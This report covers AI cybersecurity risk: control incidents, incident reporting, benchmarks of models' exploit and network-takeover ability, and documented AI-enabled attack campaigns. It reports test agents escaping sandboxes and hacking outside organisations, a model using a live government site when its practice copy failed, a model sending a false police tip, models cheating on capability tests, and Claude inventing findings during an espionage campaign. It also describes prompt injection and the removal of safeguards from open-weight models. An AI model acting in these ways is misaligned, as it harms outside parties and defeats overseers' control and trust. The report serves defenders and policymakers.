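# Cybersecurity risks from advanced AI models, and proposals for monitoring and mandatory disclosure

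## Attacks, incidents and who learns of them

Advanced AI models can find and exploit flaws in software, which helps defenders repair systems and attackers break into them. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that attackers in China had used its model Claude to target 30 companies and government agencies. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) calls this the first known large-scale campaign to run with minimal human involvement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that models under test had left their test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

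Both developments leave governments to work out who learns of such incidents and who should be told. Companies that run AI models can monitor how people use them, and lawmakers can require those companies to report what they see. How far these duties should go depends partly on what an attack consists of, what part the model played in it, and who could have noticed it.

### The stages of an intrusion

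Most intrusions follow a similar course. The attacker finds a target, gets in, spreads inside, and then takes or damages something.

An attack on a dental practice might begin with a program that scans large parts of the internet for one outdated version of online booking software. The scan finds the practice along with hundreds of other businesses. The software's maker released a fix for a flaw in that version months ago, but the practice never installed it, and the attacker uses the flaw to take control of the machine behind the booking page. That machine holds little of value except a password that the practice's IT contractor once saved there. The same password opens the computer with the patient records. The attacker copies the records, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

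The attack on the dentist was untargeted. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguishes such attacks from targeted ones, which can take months to prepare. It names the stages slightly differently (survey, delivery, breach and affect) and counts the spread through a network as part of the last. Because an attacker has to succeed at each stage, a defender can stop the attack at any of them, preferably early, because established intruders are harder to find and remove.

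Security workers also use a much more detailed list, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. MITRE currently sorts attackers' goals into fifteen tactics, from reconnaissance (gathering information for later operations) to impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data). The middle of the dentist's story involves several of these, such as stealing passwords, gaining higher permissions and moving from one machine to the next. Two tactics help attackers conceal what they are doing, one by hiding among normal activity and the other by breaking the tools defenders use to see what is going on.

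The flaw in the booking software is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. People may know of a vulnerability for years before anyone builds an exploit for it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so even a careful organisation has no fix to install. The NCSC reported in 2016 that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds and that the more capable and better-funded attackers were the ones who used them. Once a zero-day becomes public, others develop reusable attacks that threaten everyone who has not yet installed the fix, a much larger group that includes the dentist. Some intruders need no software flaw, because they misuse a legitimate feature or guess a weak password.

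### Models, agents and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model by itself produces text, including program code. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions, such as running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift to agents as a move from tasks to goals. Older AI systems mostly handle a task in one or a few exchanges, whereas an agent works towards a goal through many steps and can act directly on the computers and services around it. Agents matter much more to security than chatbots did because an intrusion is also a goal that takes many steps. A single question and answer will rarely explain what an agent did, so an investigator needs the full record of its actions,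 tool uses and stored notes.

Whether a developer can see how its model is used also depends on where the model runs. Customers use many frontier models over the internet, on computers the developer controls, so the developer can in principle see their requests. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it out of the developer's sight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment from February 2026, warned that attackers with a capable open-weight model can use AI entirely offline, beyond any oversight. Egan and Nie add that well-resourced attackers can remove such a model's safeguards by altering its files.

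### Misuse, control incidents and breaches of AI companies

Headlines about AI and hacking cover events that have little in common. One is misuse, in which a person decides to carry out an attack and uses a model to do some or most of the work, as in the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Another is an ordinary breach of an AI company, in which someone steals customer records, source code or a model's files. The intruder may not have used AI, and the breach can unfold as it would at any other business.

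In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, without a human attacker being involved. The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. Three US agencies published it in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because the US government now prefers that term.

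Under the definition, the limits may be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and forbid it. An event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the action. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might hide a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page might obey it and send out private files. NIST, NSA and CISA treat that behaviour as instructed by the attacker, so they do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident.

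The agencies then compare control incidents with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines broadly as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security rules. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a system or its data, so one event can be both. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves machinery it should have left alone, may cause a control incident without any intrusion.

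*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) illustrates the gap with a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. The copy failed to load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live site instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August, processed none of them, and said its systems were never compromised. Although no one hacked the model and it did not hack the department, Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident, and the wording about implicit limits supports that reading.

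It is harder to say whether 20 unprocessed forms are "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. So for now, the company whose agent misbehaved is usually the first to judge whether the event is significant.

The agencies also define a near miss, which is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, it would be a near miss if a test agent had an open route to the internet for a week but never used it. Such events can reveal a weak safeguard before the weakness leads to damage.

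Other researchers draw similar distinctions. Pustozerova and colleagues separate security, which protects an AI system from hostile outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. They note that conventional security reports assume an attacker and a victim, and call for a good deal of information about the attacker. That part of the report would be blank for a control incident. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that AI may be the victim or target of an incident, or that attackers or defenders may use it to deceive. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It leaves the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users to future work.

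### Who is in a position to know

Each kind of event leaves its evidence in a different place.

| Event | Developer of the model | Victim | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model that the developer hosts | Can see the requests, if its monitoring picks them out | May notice the intrusion, but often not the AI | Depends on the developer or victim | Depends on someone publishing |
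| Misuse of an open-weight model | Usually sees nothing | May notice the intrusion, but often not the AI | Depends on the victim, who may not know about the AI | Rarely learns that AI played a part |
| Control incident that reaches outsiders | Can hold the agent's records, but may check them late | May notice odd activity without knowing its source | Depends on the developer or victim | Depends on someone publishing |
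| Control incident or near miss inside the developer's own systems | Often the only party that can know | No outside victim | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
| Breach of an AI company | Is the victim, and may notice late | The company, and any customers whose data the intruder took | Depends on the company | Depends on the company or its customers |

Victims struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI because the traces of a break-in, such as a login, a command or a copied file, look much the same whether a person or an agent left them. Great speed may hint at an agent, but attackers have long used ordinary automated tools, which are also fast. The attacker's conversation with the model would settle the matter, but it is stored on the developer's computers or, with an open-weight model, on the attacker's own. Many attackers also work hard to leave no traces, and the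 NCSC observed that the more capable ones carefully remove evidence of their presence as they leave.

Even the basic facts of a breach take a long time to establish. Egan and Nie cite a reported average of eight months for an organisation to identify and contain a breach. They also describe Australia's first online census, in 2016, which crashed within hours amid speculation that a foreign state was responsible. Investigators took months to trace the failure to poor implementation, which had left the system open to an amateur attack, and found that nobody had stolen any data. Having to determine whether the attacker used AI makes such an investigation harder, and according to Egan and Nie, the US government had no systematic way to do this as of February 2026.

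Anthropic could answer that question for the 2025 campaign because the attackers had used its own service, where its staff look for abuse. Egan and Nie expect the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. This is a forecast, since nobody can count unrecognised attacks, but the reasoning is sound. The same reasoning implies that the public record over-represents models from companies that look for misuse and publish what they find. Statistics on attacks do not correct for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect help from AI, better detection or some unrelated factor, and that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely make it possible to tell which.

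Developers can miss events too. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. These researchers are guessing at what is possible, which suggests that their companies don't have a reliable count.

### Reporting and public disclosure

Incident reporting means telling an authority about an incident, possibly in confidence, while public disclosure means telling everyone, including attackers. People often use the terms interchangeably. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately "disclose" incidents. Days later, as Hoefer recounts, it put an official in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials, which is reporting. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines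 incident reporting even more loosely, as documenting and sharing cases of failure or misuse, without specifying a recipient.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, used a stricter vocabulary in slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defined incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notice typically goes one way, from company to authority, within a set period after the event. The Forum defined information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident response as containing the damage and recovering. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise list coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly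 as three separate practices.

A company can therefore do any one of these without the others, and the choice affects what it can safely write. A confidential report can name the safeguard that failed and a vulnerability that is still open. Publishing the same details could help the next attacker, and Hoefer notes that a candid account would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. But public disclosure also reaches possible victims whom no authority would think to warn, and it lets outsiders test the company's version of events. The security industry has a compromise for software flaws, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. That practice does not settle who should be told when a person or an AI agent has exploited the flaw.

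All of these steps can begin only after an incident is detected. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have prevented most of it.

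## How well AI models can find and exploit software flaws

The best models can now find unknown flaws in widely used software, write working exploits for some of them, and take over a simulated company network without human help. Most of these results come from tests in which the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the target, so a member of the public could not get the released versions to do as much.

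### Security puzzles

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from inside a small, deliberately flawed system. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, has 96 short tasks of this sort. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. In April 2026 the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles. No model could complete a puzzle at that level before April 2025.

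The institute also estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, so it can express a model's ability as a length of time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. The research non-profit METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general.

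By then the puzzles were too easy to measure the best models. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could read and write. When the institute lifts that limit, success rates rise so high that it can no longer calculate a time. The estimates also rest partly on experts' guesses, because the institute timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks. So the direction of the trend is much more certain than its current speed. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag puzzles in September 2026 because they had also become too easy to measure the best models.

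Even a hard security puzzle leaves out most of what makes a real attack difficult. The puzzle's designer has made sure that a flaw exists, the system is small, and the model needs only one or two skills at a time.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes long, precise work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, an AI agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent then has two hours to run code it should not be permitted to run, and proves success by retrieving a flag. A separate AI agent checks the record to confirm that the exploit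 used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), and OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12.

These percentages understate the models' abilities in some ways. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and each model had only one attempt per task. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it kept producing new exploits without levelling off. Both leading models also often broke in through a flaw other than the assigned one. The main score excludes these break-ins, and counting them raises Mythos Preview's total to 226 and GPT-5.5's to 210.

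Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defences switched off, such as randomising where a program keeps its data in memory. They then turned these defences back on and re-ran the tasks each model had solved. The number solved fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5. Most modern systems already have these defences, which stopped the large majority of the exploits, although an attacker may need only one that works. The test also has no tasks on Windows, iPhones or Android.

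Scores have risen since. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3%, and the less restricted version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%. OpenAI tested its own models on a revised set of 869 tasks without a time limit, so these figures are not directly comparable with the May results. The announcement includes no security scores for Google's models.

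A model can also score high by remembering published flaws from its training data. ExploitBench, another test that OpenAI used, contains 41 published flaws in Chrome's engine, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, warns that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% under looser limits. Memory probably explains only part of Astra's drop, because the new set may also be harder: some of its flaws may not permit a full exploit.

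Shortcuts also make the scores harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 post reporting cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability tests. The checking agent in ExploitGym guards against one form of cheating. It did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while agents were working on ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

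### Unknown flaws in real software

In a more demanding kind of test, the agent receives a piece of real software and a goal, but no information about whether or where a flaw exists. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to, in a statement reposted in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (2026). The oldest flaw it had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

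The bigger change was in exploitation. According to an extract from Anthropic's advice to defenders, posted as *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 already found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked but was much less effective at building exploits. In one test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to a commentary on the website Mythos.

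Those results come from a developer testing its own model. An outside company, Irregular, ran a comparable test on GPT-6 Astra. The test has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, none with a planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser's engine and an up-to-date phone. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

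OpenAI's own experts reported that GPT-6 Astra compromised a widely used browser and an operating system when asked to. They supervised the model, which could use up to 64 helper agents, but did not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took control within 12 hours.

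Because of this and the benchmark scores, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Outsiders cannot easily reconcile OpenAI's and Irregular's findings, because neither company names its targets and they may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI describes two successes in detail, which is weak public evidence for the word "many" in its own definition. However, the label worked against OpenAI's interests, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Even by Irregular's more cautious account, the model found serious flaws in products that people use every day.

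### Taking over a simulated company

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine, and the rest of the intrusion may take dozens more steps. Testers measure how well models carry out these steps using cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the test skips the initial break-in. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment.

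The AI Security Institute planted flaws in both ranges. In December 2026 it published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had gone through a security review, with no planted way in, so the models had to find a path that the designers did not know about.

| Results published | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
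|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None in 10 runs; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
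| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11, before a technical fault stopped the twelfth run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the details of the two incomplete Zero Energy records. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The gains are not confined to one developer. The institute had already concluded this in the spring from GPT-5.5's results, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

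Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three caveats to the Zero Energy result: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The Last Ones is similarly limited because it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, an intruder who sets off alarms may lose access before reaching anything valuable.

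Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters, because the models have recently improved least at evasion, which the ranges hardly test. Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 22 narrower tasks in three areas. The model succeeded every time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks. It succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

Given these results, an influential sceptical finding no longer holds for networks that nobody is defending. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was reported as concluding that AI could not yet run reliable attacks from end to end without people. That fits the range results for models of the time, since Opus 4.6, released that month, got through half the steps of The Last Ones on average and never finished. Two months later Mythos Preview could finish, but not reliably, succeeding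 three times in ten. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had finished a harder range in every run. The finding may still hold for networks with a competent security team, though attackers who want easy money can look for victims without one.

### How far open-weight models lag

The developers of the best-scoring models can refuse requests, block users or limit who gets access. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's standard filters on, for instance, it produced no exploits. Such filters do not constrain someone who downloads an open-weight model. How long access controls can help therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the closed ones.

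In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, but the institute regards this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The models' own safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

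If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due between August and November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the window runs from January to April 2027. These dates are rough. The institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump of April 2026. In July, the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested one newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading American closed models. But access controls could delay attackers for years instead of months only if the lag became several times longer.

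Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. A long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the developers' list prices, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker on the ranges, but an attacker with thousands of possible targets may prefer many cheap attempts to fewer attempts with a stronger model.

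### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders need most of the same abilities. A software maker can run a model on its own code and fix the flaws it finds before anyone attacks. Writing an exploit also helps show which reported flaws are dangerous enough to fix first and whether a protection works. Staff at the AI Security Institute used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found in the browser and operating system.

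How much defenders gain from AI models that can find flaws depends heavily on how fast they can fix them. Publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives the agent both the vulnerable program and the code of the repair, much like what an attacker has on the day an update appears. As models get better at this task, users have less time to install an update before attackers can exploit the flaw. A dental practice that leaves its booking software unpatched for months was already taking a risk when exploiting the flaw required scarce skills, and that risk grows as models improve.

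Lower costs help both attackers and defenders, but in different ways. GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym cost about $35 each on average. With standard defences off, that comes to roughly $260 per working exploit, including failed attempts. Irregular estimated that a success with GPT-6 Astra costs about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal prices for the text each model processes. A defender can spend the same money to find the same flaw, and one repair to a shared program can protect everyone who uses it. But the defender then has to test the repair and install it on every machine, which takes staff time that a cheaper model may not save, and the exploit remains useful to attackers until that work is done.

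Decisions about who can use a model can favour either defenders or attackers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with a programme for defenders whose partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Such early access gives the makers of widely used software some months to look for flaws before comparable models spread. But restrictions can also hinder defenders, and a refusal is a greater obstacle for a security team that follows the rules than for an attacker with a capable open-weight model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, and that OpenAI had responded with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted users. At its launch, the general version of GPT-6 Astra would review code and help repair it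 but refused to write exploits, even to confirm that a flaw was real.

The advantage will probably differ more between organisations than between attackers and defenders as a whole. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now. The AI Security Institute had given familiar advice in April: install updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. The ExploitGym results support this emphasis on basics, since ordinary protections, when switched on, stopped most of the exploits the best models had written. A large software company can combine those basics with early access to the strongest models, while a small business depends on its suppliers to find the flaws and benefits only when it installs their updates.

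## What attackers have been found doing with AI models

Attackers have so far used AI models mostly to carry out familiar attacks faster and against more targets. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see what people ask its models to do and has published several accounts of misuse. In late 2026 cybersecurity agencies in several countries also reported attacks by AI agents, but they released few figures.

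### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and company investigators had identified the accounts. The study excluded other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show which techniques the person was using.

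They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to the MITRE catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. Each observation records something a person used Claude for. Some of these people may never have attacked anyone, because the study also includes accounts with no known victim.

Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to spread inside a network after breaking in. Other attackers may well have written malware with Claude and then spread through the victim's network without its help, which the account records would not show.

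Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts. Up to 35 points reflect the user, including how clear their intent is, how skilled they seem and whether they try to avoid detection. Up to another 35 reflect how much the model could contribute to the harm, with higher scores for interfaces that let users automate actions. Up to 30 reflect the actual or potential consequences.

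Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. If an attacker scores 30 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution, and 0 for impact because nobody knows of a victim, multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 60. Guru and colleagues preferred addition because they wanted to notice people who had built working malware but not yet used it. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

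The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second half. Requests also moved towards later stages of an attack. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access, fell by 8.6%. The 54 accounts that used Claude to spread inside networks averaged a risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

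### How much the rise in risk proves

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and the timing makes this a serious possibility. The second half of the study begins around September 2025, when Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign it disclosed that November. The company responded by improving the filters it uses to find attacks, so accounts from the second half may look more dangerous partly because it had become better at recognising dangerous ones.

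People's use of the model changed much less than the scores did. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and the balance between early and late stages of an attack stayed about the same. The steady median makes it less likely that scores rose only because investigators recorded more detail in the second half. If many accounts sat just below the boundary for medium risk, a small increase would have moved a large share of them across it. Newer models could also have raised scores even if people asked for the same things, because one part of the score depends on how much the model can help.

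Claude graded the attackers' technical skill from their requests and their use of tools. Relying on a company's own model to produce its misuse figures is questionable, so Guru and colleagues recalculated the scores without the skill grade. The six riskiest accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 accounts barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the old and new rankings. The skill grade therefore probably explains little of the rise. However, the recalculated scores still depend partly on Anthropic's other automated tools, because its safety classifiers contribute to the impact score.

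Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their sample cannot establish this. The share of risky accounts among the 832 selected could increase even if the total number of attackers using AI fell or stayed the same. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who used another developer's service or ran an open-weight model. It is useful for understanding what known attackers wanted from Claude, but it is much weaker evidence of a trend among attackers in general.

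### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them. Over ten days, the company banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

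Human operators chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude agents then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. An operator reviewed the results and decided whether to attack. Once inside, the agents collected passwords, worked out what each one opened, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Operators approved access to particularly sensitive systems and made the final decision on what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

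Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pattern and volume of requests, which at times came several per second, much faster than a person could type. But it does not define a unit of tactical work, so the figure means only that AI did most of the hands-on work. People still made a few decisions, which determined who the victims were and what they lost.

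Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle is probably smaller now, because GPT-6.2 Astra could hardly have completed every Zero Energy run if it regularly relied on made-up passwords.

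The group's methods were otherwise ordinary. It relied overwhelmingly on freely available security software, and its own engineering was mainly to connect that software to Claude and keep track of each operation. In the later study of banned accounts, the group received the maximum risk score of 100 even though it used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack, which the MITRE catalogue has no way to record.

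Outsiders could check little of this account. Anthropic did not name any victims or publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations could have used to search their own records for the same attackers.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and cautions that they are not typical misuse. They are evidence of what some attackers achieved, but not of how common such attacks are.

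| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies in several industries, including an airline and an energy company | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another |
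| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50, including government agencies | Student data, citizens' names and addresses, and more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| One French-speaking activist | 42, including European political parties, media and think tanks | Access to at least 14 of them, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases |
| Russian-speaking criminal actor | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI supplier's access keys |

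The Russian-speaking espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Attackers normally have to spend time building a replacement once security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, which used to give defenders an advantage. Anthropic argues that automating this work shifts the burden back onto defenders, though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

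Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation. In July 2026 Microsoft had also described how the group reached hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi providers. That description helps confirm that the attacks happened, but not Anthropic's account of how much AI contributed.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole data and demanded money not to publish it. They reached many victims at once by breaking into companies that supply software to other businesses. In one such attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from the supplier's customers. Anthropic says the operators often understood little about the systems they were in and left the details to the model.

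Anthropic describes how the activist used stolen data in an anonymously hosted search service, where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. The service combined data the activist had stolen with tens of millions of entries from older leaks. The activist also broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw.

That flaw is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that none of the attacks depended on an entirely novel technique, because attackers can exploit a new flaw in a familiar way. Most of the attackers in these cases relied on stolen passwords, missing updates, exposed services and deceptive messages, which security teams have faced for years.

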